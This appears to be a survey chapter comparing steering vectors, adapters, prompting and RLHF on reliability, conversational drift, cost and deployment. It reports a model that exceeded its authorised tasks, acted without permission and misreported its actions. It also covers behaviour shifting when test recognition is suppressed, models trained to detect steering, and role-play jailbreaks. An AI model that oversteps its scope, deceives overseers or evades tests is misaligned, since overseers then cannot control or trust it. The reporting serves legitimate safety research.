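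A steering vector is a small edit, but it can have broad effects because later layers use the same activations for many purposes. The evidence does not show that vectors affect other traits or safety less than adapters do. When a vector and an adapter produced an emotion about equally often, the adapter degraded the text less. When both were derived from the same insecure code, the vector led to more harmful answers, though it was applied at three times its original strength.

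None of these experiments compares steering with RLHF when both are equally successful at changing the same behaviour. A fair test for sycophancy would adjust a vector, an adapter and a prompt until all three reduced agreement with false claims by the same amount, then compare their side effects. Without such a test, a developer should assume that steering against sycophancy will change other social behaviours, and should measure those behaviours before release.

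## Reliability on new inputs and in long conversations

A developer might test an anti-sycophancy steering vector on 100 prompts in which the user makes a mistake. Suppose the vector makes the model 20 percentage points more likely to correct the user on 70 of the prompts and 20 points less likely on the other 30. The average gain is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 20 = 8 points. A second vector that raised the chance of a correction by 8 points on every prompt would have the same average gain but be far more reliable.

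Standard statistics on the average don't reveal the difference. The standard error of the first vector's average is about 1.8 points, so the developer could be confident that the vector helps on average, even though it backfires on nearly a third of the prompts. The average also depends on the mix of prompts. If the 30 bad cases are all medical questions, and such questions make up 70% of those sent to a medical service, the vector lowers corrections there by 8 points on average.

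### Vectors that backfire

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to report this variation prompt by prompt, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They applied CAA to 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, using the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each question, they subtracted the logit of the other answer from that of the answer that shows the behaviour, at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. The slope of a line through these differences measures how well steering works. If the difference rises from 1 to 3 as the strength goes from −1 to 1, the slope is 1.

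On several data sets, the slope was negative for almost half the questions, meaning that the vector pushed the model away from the intended answer on those questions. A negative slope doesn't always change the answer, though. If the gap falls from 3 to 2.5, the same answer is still more likely, though its probability falls from 95% to 92%.

Some of the variation was unrelated to the behaviour being steered. On one data set, steering worked better when the target answer was labelled A, and on another when it was labelled B. Tan and colleagues had already balanced the labels in the data used to make the vectors, so balancing them does not solve the problem.

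They also tested the vectors after adding instructions for or against the behaviour to the system prompt or the user's message. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts usually worked well on the changed ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. However, their effect was weaker on average. The vectors transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings. This is a drawback for developers, who often use steering to get behaviour the model would not normally show.

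### What predicts a reliable vector

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 2 7B on 36 similar data sets to look for the cause. Steering moved the model in the wrong direction on about a third of all test questions, close to the share in the invented example above. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across data sets.

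The best vectors came from data in which the differences between activations pointed in similar directions. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the differences were (2, 1) and (4, 1), and their cosine similarities with their average are about 0.99 and 1.00. If the second difference had been (−1, 1), the average would be (0.5, 1), the similarities would be only 0.80 and 0.32, and the resulting vector would not describe either question well.

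More data is unlikely to fix this. With 200 to 500 training examples, Braun and colleagues got almost the same vector each time they drew a new sample, yet steering was still unreliable on many data sets. Changing the prompts used to make the vector didn't help much either. Seven kinds of prompt gave vectors with similarities as low as 0.07, but all seven worked about equally well on average. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, concludes that a single direction is often too simple to represent the behaviour.

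The other useful predictor was how cleanly the two sets of activations separate along the vector. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between separation and steering success, but it measured separation by the size of the difference between the two sets' averages, while Braun and colleagues also took account of the spread within each set. Two sets whose averages are 10 apart overlap heavily if the spread within each is 10, but sets whose averages are only 2 apart hardly overlap if the spread is 0.5. Overlap is therefore a better check for developers than the length of the vector, although Braun and colleagues' evidence comes from one old model answering multiple-choice questions.

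### From one answer to long texts

Multiple-choice tests measure only one token of output, though chat models write hundreds. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) tested difference-in-means vectors on summaries of up to 300 tokens, using 13 models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. The vectors controlled sentiment, topic and readability, but increased toxicity only at strengths that badly damaged the text.

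The results for Llama 3 1B show how reliability can conflict with quality. At a strength of 1, summaries of news articles had an average sentiment score of 0.20, with a spread of 0.5, so many summaries must have stayed neutral or negative. At a strength of 2, the average rose to 0.79 and the spread fell to 0.1. But across all the models, strengths above 2 substantially degraded the text. The models first invented facts that suited the requested sentiment, and at higher strengths repeated the same words.

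Adding a matching instruction to the prompt allowed weaker steering. With the instruction, Gemma 3 12B reached a sentiment score of about 0.5 at a steering strength of 0.5, while steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5. In these tests, combining the two gave stronger control than prompting or steering alone, and moderate strengths gave the best balance between control and text quality.

In longer texts, errors can accumulate. The model stores information about earlier tokens in an attention cache and uses it to generate later ones, so each edit continues to affect the output. *VERS* (2026) cites a finding that editing every token made output incoherent after a few turns of conversation. Its own method steers a reasoning model only at paragraph breaks, about 36 times per answer. This removed 99–100% of the paragraphs that expressed doubt, with no sign of fading up to the 50th paragraph.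 Adding a random vector of the same length in the same places did not have this effect. But the test identified doubt by certain marker words, so it doesn't show that the model had become more certain.

Steering made the text worse in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which had a model write a long story from its own earlier passages while following a planned arc on the Beaufort scale of wind strength. A judge model marked 50% of passages as degenerate without any intervention, 44% with prompting, 65% with a fixed steering vector and 58% with steering that adapted to the text. The steered models sometimes started writing like a chat assistant in the middle of the story. With prompting, the story followed the planned arc only weakly.

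Stopping steering early can reduce the damage. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) steered OLMo 3 7B only at the end of the prompt and the start of the reply, and kept most of the effect on refusals with less loss of ability. With steering at only the last token of the prompt, the model wrote "Sorry" and continued with a refusal. This approach should work best when the first few words determine the rest of the reply. It may work less well for correcting mistakes, since a model can open with a correction and give in two turns later.

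### Does trained behaviour carry over?

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk and colleagues, 2023) compared training methods on new inputs in summarisation and instruction-following tasks. Models trained with RLHF handled new inputs better than models trained with supervised fine-tuning, but their outputs were less varied.

We would expect the loss of variety from the formula for the ideal policy, which shifts probability towards the highest-scoring replies. This shift is useful when only one reply is right, but not when a user asks for ten different story ideas.

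Good generalisation on average doesn't guarantee any particular behaviour, even for a leading developer. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond its authorised tasks. It also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done.

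According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued without asking the user for permission, or relied on external tools when this was unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and communication.

The model had improved at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's explanation that it is hard to make an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. If Jain is right, training for persistence may have weakened restraint, but OpenAI still plans to investigate the cause. The press accounts don't give failure rates or say which training stage was responsible. The case shows that a newer model can be worse than its predecessor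 on a trait the developer cares about, but not that steering would have done better.

### Why instructions fade in conversation

A model's attention to an instruction tends to fall as the conversation grows. After a user has repeated a false claim for ten turns, for example, the developer's instruction to correct mistakes is far back in the text. If attention were spread evenly, a 20-token instruction would receive 10% of it in a 200-token conversation and 0.4% in a 5,000-token one. Real attention is uneven, so the decline can be slower, but new text still tends to reduce the instruction's share.

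*DIAL* (2026) joined ten AxBench requests into one conversation and named the desired concept only in the first turn. Prompting scored 0.64 in the second turn and 0.20 in the tenth, close to the 0.16 of a model with no intervention. A LoRA version of the paper's own method fell from 0.46 to 0.14 over the same turns. That adapter was trained to follow a line of text naming the concept, which the later turns lacked, so the result doesn't show that an adapter trained for one fixed behaviour would become less effective over a conversation.

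The main version of DIAL lasted longer, but its score still fell to 0.75 by the tenth turn. The researchers had trained it only on single replies. When they placed one to four unrelated earlier turns before half of the training requests, its score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout the conversation. A developer who wants a model to keep correcting users should therefore include long conversations in the training data.

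Software can add a steering vector at every turn, so the vector doesn't fade as an instruction does, but its effect can still weaken. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) tested steering in 20-turn conversations, using a single score that combined expression of the concept with fluency. Other steering methods drifted over the conversation. The paper's own method, which first removes directions along which other concepts also vary, kept a score of 80% throughout and eventually matched a system prompt. Removing those directions may therefore make steering more durable as well as more effective. Because the score combines two qualities, a fall can mean that the concept faded, that the text got worse, or both.

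### Drift away from the assistant

A model can also drift from its trained manner without being told to forget it. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues studied this drift in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They prompted each model to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a jester, and averaged its activations in each role. The assistant axis is the model's average activation as a normal assistant minus its average across the roles.

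The researchers then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with other models playing the users. The activations stayed near the assistant end of the axis during coding and writing help, but moved well away from it in conversations resembling therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI.

The user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, so this drift was not simply a slow build-up. The message explained only about 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. In one conversation, a prompt had made Qwen act as a broker of inside information, but a series of ordinary practical questions brought it back to the normal range. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the attempts.

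To limit drift, Lu and colleagues introduced activation capping. With *v* for the axis scaled to length 1 and τ for the lowest permitted value along it, the edit is:

$$h' = h - \min(h\cdot v-\tau,\ 0)\,v$$

Suppose *v* is (1, 0) and τ is 2. An activation of (5, 3) stays the same, because its value along *v* is already above 2. An activation of (0.5, 3) becomes (2, 3).

The researchers set the limit, τ, at the 25th percentile of the values they recorded across normal and role-playing replies. This is roughly the average for normal assistant replies. If those replies are spread evenly around their average, about half of them fall below the limit, and capping changes them too. Capping had to act on several layers at once to be useful, 8 of the 64 in Qwen and 16 of the 80 in Llama.

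On 1,100 prompts that used a role to obtain harmful help, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of ability. Between 65% and 89% of such prompts had succeeded on the three original models, so roughly a quarter to a third would still succeed after a reduction of this size. The researchers also used these same tests to choose the layers and the limit, so the results would probably be somewhat worse on new prompts.

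The evidence for long conversations is more limited, consisting of a few case studies. In one, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and said relatives were worried. The original model told the user, "You're not losing touch with reality", which Lu and colleagues regard as sycophantic. The capped model hedged and encouraged healthier behaviour. The researchers replayed the same user messages to both models, but a real user might have responded differently to the more cautious replies.

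A cap may also need adjusting for each group of users. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that limits set on English text did not transfer to other languages in Qwen 3 32B. If normal replies in another language fall below the English limit, capping changes them as well as replies that have drifted.

### When a model can tell that it is being steered

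Researchers also use steering in safety tests, for example by making a model more willing to comply and checking whether harmful behaviour appears. These tests assume that the model cannot detect the steering, because a model that could might behave differently from how it would in normal use.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to report whether someone had added a concept vector to their activations and to name the concept. They trained LoRA adapters on 500 concepts and tested the models on 121 new ones. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the vectors and named 71.2% of the concepts, with no false alarms. Llama 3 8B detected only 43.3% of the vectors. Without this training, no model detected more than 8.1%.

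Detection carried over to new concepts but not to every kind of vector. It worked well for other methods whose vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as CAA's, but the detection rate fell below 10% for methods whose vectors pointed in different directions. The adapters had evidently learned to recognise a family of directions rather than interference in general.

Being able to detect steering did not help the models resist it. All five models tested were easier to steer towards wrong answers to factual questions after the training, by 4 to 25 percentage points. This was partly because strong steering often made the original models too incoherent to give the intended wrong answer, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave it. The training also weakened safety. Without any steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests, up from 1% before the training.

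For now, these results do not invalidate tests that use steering, because models without special training rarely reported a vector. However, the experiment measured only what models report, and a model might respond to a vector without reporting it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa cite work on open models that found internal signs of detection, which the final layers suppressed.

The usual control, adding a random vector of the same size, would not rule this out. The trained version of Gemma 2 9B correctly reported no concept for 94% of random vectors, so it could behave normally in the control run and differently in the real test. A better control would add a vector for an unrelated concept, made the same way as the one under test.

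## Cost, access and use in practice

A developer who wants a chat model to correct users' mistakes pays for examples and training, and then for every reply. Some of these costs differ by factors of thousands between methods, while others hardly differ at all. Llama 2 7B is a convenient model for comparing the methods. It has 32 layers of width 4,096 and about 7 billion weights, which take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

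### Making the change

PPO needs four networks, assumed here to have 7 billion weights each. It trains the policy and the value function, which take 12 bytes of memory per weight, and only runs the reward model and the reference model, which take 2 bytes per weight. The total is 196 gigabytes before counting activations. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model. With LoRA, the reference model is the policy network with the adapter switched off, so one frozen copy is enough.

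Running the model on one token takes about 7 billion multiplications. Training on that token takes about three times as many, or twice as many with LoRA. PPO takes the equivalent of ten runs for every token of a new reply: one to generate the token, three to compute the other networks' outputs, and six to train the policy and the value function. The table's estimates are for 100,000 replies sampled by PPO, a steering vector computed from 300 pairs, and hardware that performs 200 trillion multiplications per second.

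| | PPO, all weights | DPO, all weights | DPO, rank-8 LoRA | Difference-in-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 300 |
| Memory before activations | 196 GB | 98 GB | 14.2 GB | 14 GB |
| Multiplications | 3.0 × 10¹⁸ | 2.2 × 10¹⁷ | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| Time at full speed | 4 hours | 19 minutes | 14 minutes | 8 seconds |
| Size of the result | 14 GB | 14 GB | 40 MB | 8 KB |

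For a model this small, annotators cost more than computation. If an annotator spends three minutes on each pair, 10,000 pairs take 500 hours and 300 pairs take 15 hours. Most of the vector's computing time goes to tuning. Hsu and colleagues needed 65 minutes to search for a single fixed coefficient, about 500 times as long as the 8 seconds in the table.

Reinforcement learning takes longer in practice than the table suggests, because a model generates its replies one token at a time and reads all its weights for each token. In *EpiLoRA*, Tran and Yu (2026) used GRPO to train an adapter for Qwen3.8 27B on mathematics problems, with answers of up to 8,192 tokens. A run of 100 steps took about 10 hours on one H100 GPU, with roughly 70% of that time spent generating answers. A conventional 16-bit setup took 14.7 hours.

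Their system saves memory by training the adapter on the same 8-bit weights that the generating software uses. With shorter answers, it could train the 27B model on a single 48-gigabyte GPU. The model then scored 60.8% on two mathematics tests, against 61.7% after 16-bit training on two A100 GPUs. A program checked the answers, whereas RLHF would need more memory for a reward model. In the RLHF experiments by Sidahmed and colleagues, LoRA needed about three-quarters of the memory of full training, a much smaller saving than in the table. They note that the saving depends on the hardware and the length of the examples.

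### What every reply costs

If a service adds a 100-token instruction to 10 million requests, it processes a billion extra tokens. At $1 per million tokens, that would cost $1,000, though a provider can store the processed instruction and reuse it.

The instruction also takes up memory while the model replies. Llama 2 7B stores two vectors of 4,096 numbers per token in each layer, so 100 tokens take up 26 million numbers, or 52 megabytes. The model multiplies each of those numbers once for every new token, which adds 0.4% to its usual 7 billion multiplications. A separate rank-8 adapter on all the matrices adds 20 million multiplications, or 0.3%. Scaling and adding a steering vector takes about 4,000 multiplications and as many additions, which is negligible. A merged adapter or a fully trained model adds no computation.

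In the note *On representation steering*, Wu (2025), the lead researcher on AxBench, objects to papers that call steering efficient without doing such calculations. A prompt takes up a smaller share of computing resources as conversations get longer. With 4,096 tokens of context, a 100-token instruction takes about 2.5% of the memory for stored tokens, and with 16,000 tokens it takes less than 1%. Wu concludes that prompting needs negligible extra computing resources in realistic use, while vectors and adapters still need extra files and engineering. The conclusion holds, but some of the figures are unreliable. The note gives the extra computation for the same prompt as both 0.0001% and 0.008%, and it calculates the memory for stored tokens as if each layer had a single attention head.

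Measured slowdowns are much larger than these counts suggest, because software has to interrupt the model's normal computation to make the edit. *EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) measured the slowdown for a 1.5-billion-parameter model in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. For a single short request, speed fell from 68 tokens per second to 61 with steering at one layer, 53 with steering at all 28 layers, and 44 with three vectors at every layer. With many requests at once and long replies, the same three settings reduced throughput by only 4%, 6% and 9%. The relative slowdown should be smaller for larger models, which spend more time on ordinary computation.

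The choice of software can matter more than the choice of method. In the test with many long replies, EasySteer was 11 times as fast as pyreft and 22 times as fast as repeng, two older steering programs.

More elaborate steering methods need extra computation at different stages. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) separates one-time training, setup for each new concept, and the extra work per token. HyperSteer, which uses a second network to produce a vector from a written description, more than triples the time needed to process the prompt but adds no work per token afterwards. The paper's own method, FLAS, needs less computation at the start but has to compute a new edit for every token.

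### Serving many versions at once

A provider may want a different version of the model for each customer. Storing 100 fully trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter model takes 1.4 terabytes. The base model alone takes 14 gigabytes. Adding 100 of the adapters in the table brings the total to 18 gigabytes, while 100 steering vectors add less than a megabyte. Adapters for larger models can take much more storage. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) gives an example in which each adapter takes 2 gigabytes, so 500 of them take a terabyte. The provider spreads them across its servers, which fetch each adapter when a customer needs it.

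Merging an adapter into the base model avoids any delay, but the merged model can serve only one customer. Merging also works badly when the base model stores its weights at low precision. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart, an adapter that raises a weight from 0.30 to 0.34 has no effect, because the result rounds back to 0.30. Tran and Yu point out that small changes from fine-tuning can be lost to rounding in this way.

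Providers therefore keep adapters separate. This adds only 0.3% more multiplications but slows responses by more than that, because the GPU runs each adapter as a chain of small jobs and spends longer waiting between them than doing the arithmetic. On a partition of a recent NVIDIA GPU, Tran and Yu found that one rank-64 adapter added 16% to Qwen3 8B's response time with 16-bit weights, 26% with 8-bit weights and 43% with 4-bit weights. The percentage rises because lower precision speeds up the base model but not the adapter. Their software runs part of the adapter while the GPU is still loading the base model's weights, which reduced the delay to 9–14% on an H100 with an 8-bit model.

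*Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found little slowdown from switching between three adapters on consumer graphics cards. The two results are compatible, since the slowdown from switching between adapters is separate from the slowdown from running one at all.

*LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) saves time by dropping each adapter partway through the reply and letting the base model finish. This increased the number of requests served up to threefold and reduced accuracy by an average of 2.9% in relative terms across four tasks. Like steering only the first few tokens, this method should work best when the start of a reply determines the rest.

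### Who can use which method

Customers of a closed model can prompt it, and they can fine-tune it if the provider sells that service. They can steer its activations only if the provider lets them supply steering vectors or choose from ready-made ones.

People who run an open-weight model themselves can use all the methods, and the tools are no longer hard to find. The server in llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, has options for loading both "control vectors" (steering vectors) and LoRA adapters at a chosen strength, according to its Debian manual page.

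vLLM needs an add-on for steering. One is Cooney's *vLLM-lens*, from a UK government code repository, which accepts a different vector with each request. vLLM processes tokens from many users together, so the add-on tracks which tokens belong to which request and edits only those. Requests with steering vectors, with LoRA adapters and with neither can therefore share one copy of the model.

Steering code added to an inference engine can fail without any visible error. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) used custom steering code built on vLLM, which cut experiments from several hours to tens of minutes. But when vLLM recomputed its stored results for earlier tokens, it left the steering out. Small numerical errors also affected long chains of reasoning, so the experiments were repeated with variations of the same problems to compensate. A company that steers a product would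 need to test regularly that the steering vector is still being applied.

Some hosting services accept a customer's LoRA adapter but not a steering vector. A customer can sometimes get around this by writing the vector as a rank-1 adapter, without any training. It requires a direction *u* along which the layer's input *x* has nearly the same large value, *k*, for every token. The adapter then uses

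$$A=\frac{u^\top}{k},\qquad B=\alpha v,\qquad BAx=\frac{u\cdot x}{k}\,\alpha v\approx\alpha v$$

If *k* is 50 and the actual values range from 47 to 53, the steering strength varies by up to 6% either way. Many models seem to have such directions, but the customer would need the model's weights and activations to find one, so the method doesn't help with a closed model.

### Switching a change off

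A developer can stop adding a steering vector or unload a separate adapter between requests. Undoing full training means reloading the old weights, which took OpenAI about a day when it withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update. Anyone who has a model's weights can use further training to remove behaviour that its developer trained in.

Even steering is not fully reversible within a conversation. If a developer turns off a faulty vector after five replies, those replies stay in the context, and the model will use them as input for the sixth. Starting a new conversation removes them.

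Ostermann and colleagues warn that steering also complicates accountability, because a provider can switch it on for some replies and not others without changing the weights. To investigate a complaint, the provider would need a record of the vector and coefficient used for each reply.

### Training a control that users can set

Halving the coefficient of an ordinary steering vector does not necessarily halve its effect, because nothing in the vector's construction ensures this. *DIAL*, from October 2026, trains for intermediate levels directly. It keeps the base model frozen and gives a small adapter a written instruction, such as "Keep it short", and a number α for how closely to follow it.

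The training target combines the model's next-token probabilities with and without the instruction:

$$\pi_\alpha \propto \pi_{without}^{\,1-\alpha}\;\pi_{with}^{\,\alpha}$$

Suppose the next token either begins a correction or goes along with the user's mistake. The model begins a correction 20% of the time without the instruction and 60% of the time with it. The formula gives 38% at α = 0.5, 60% at α = 1 and 90% at α = 2. Computing this directly requires running the model twice for every token. DIAL's adapter learns to imitate the result with one run per token. It is trained on the steered model's own replies at values of α between 0.5 and 2, so nobody has to write or grade example replies.

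The edit works like activation capping, except that the adapter computes a new direction and a new minimum value along it for each token, and the minimum depends on α. The adapter also learns how far to restore the activation's original length afterwards.

On Gemma 2 9B, DIAL's score for expressing a concept, on a scale from 0 to 2, rose steadily from 0.20 at α = 0.5 to 1.42 at α = 2. Its overall AxBench score at α = 2 was 1.06, about the same as prompting's 1.05, and using both together gave 1.20. At α = 1, DIAL is trained to match the prompted model but scored only 0.76, so it does not fully imitate prompting.

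Exact requirements were harder to meet. On 541 requests with rules that a program can check, a version of DIAL trained on more varied instructions satisfied 54% at best. Prompting satisfied 73%, and the two together at α = 1 satisfied 77%. High levels can also make replies less coherent. *DIAL* leaves negative levels, which would steer away from a style or topic, to future work.

The adapter has 20.6 million parameters, about as many as the rank-8 adapter in the cost comparison. It took 4 GPU-hours to train, compared with 19 for FLAS and 102 for HyperSteer. With the adapter, the model kept 96–99% of its normal throughput in vLLM, compared with 84–86% for FLAS. Because the adapter takes the instruction as text, one training run can cover instructions that were not in the training data. This removes much of the work of steering each new behaviour, though customers of a closed model could still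 use the adapter only if the provider offered it.

### What developers use in 2026

Developers of the main models with published training methods, including DeepSeek and Z.ai, use preference training and reinforcement learning. Adapters are common where one base model has to do many jobs. Tran and Yu list several services, including one from Thinking Machines, that train adapters for many customers on shared models. Adapters also suit devices with little memory, because one base model with small adapters takes less room than several models. Apple took this approach in 2024, with separate adapters for tasks such as summarising and proofreading. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* describes EdgeLoRA, a newer system for serving several adapters on such devices.

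Steering is still mostly a research method. Ostermann and colleagues searched the abstracts of major language-processing conferences and of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The number of papers mentioning steering rose from 3 in 2020 to 188 in 2025, when about 1,800 mentioned prompting. These counts are rough because the search only matched words.

The best-known public use of steering was a demonstration in May 2024, when Anthropic let people talk to Golden Gate Claude, the steered version of Claude 3 Sonnet, for about a day. Developers also steer models in tests before release. Before launching Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, to check whether its good behaviour depended on that recognition. Misbehaviour increased in some of the tests.

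The start-up Goodfire has offered a hosted service for steering open models with SAE features. No major developer seems to have announced that it steers a released chat model in normal use, although a provider could do so without telling anyone.

One objection to steering in a product is that the developer could train for the desired behaviour directly, with better examples or a better reward. Some researchers who work on steering reply that certain changes are easier to express through concepts the model has already learned than through a prompt or a set of examples. A vector also has fewer numbers to fit than an adapter, so it may pick up fewer accidental features of the examples. This argument suits SAE features better than averaged vectors, which are computed from examples that somebody chose. But SAE features came last among the main methods in AxBench, and the argument will remain weak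 until they compete with prompts on behaviours that developers want.

### Eight ratings and some advice

Ostermann and colleagues rate each method on eight criteria, using published results rather than new experiments. In the table, + means studies commonly show the method has the quality, − means they report a limitation or drawback on that criterion, and 0 means the evidence is mixed or thin. "Trained edits" are methods such as ReFT.

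| | Prompting | Full fine-tuning and RLHF | LoRA | Averaged vectors | Trained edits | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0 | + | + | + | + | 0 |
| Generalisation | 0 | + | + | 0 | + | + |
| Specificity | 0 | − | 0 | + | + | + |
| Low computing cost | + | − | + | + | 0 | − |
| Little data needed | + | − | 0 | + | 0 | − |
| Easy to combine | + | − | + | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ease of use | + | − | − | 0 | 0 | 0 |
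| Reversibility | + | − | + | + | + | + |

The ratings are meant to be indicative, and some seem too generous to steering. Averaged vectors get a plus for reliability on inputs like those used to build them, but Braun and colleagues found that such vectors shifted Llama 2 away from the intended behaviour on about a third of questions from the same data sets. The plus for computation reflects how quickly a developer can compute a vector, but leaves out the search for a good coefficient. The ratings also leave out raw performance, so a method with more pluses isn't necessarily better.

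They recommend full fine-tuning or RLHF for lasting changes that should apply everywhere, adapters for separate tasks, prompts for quick experiments, and steering for changes that are temporary or apply only under certain conditions. They add that steering does not guarantee safety or long-term stability, so a developer should combine it with monitoring and tests of the model's behaviour.
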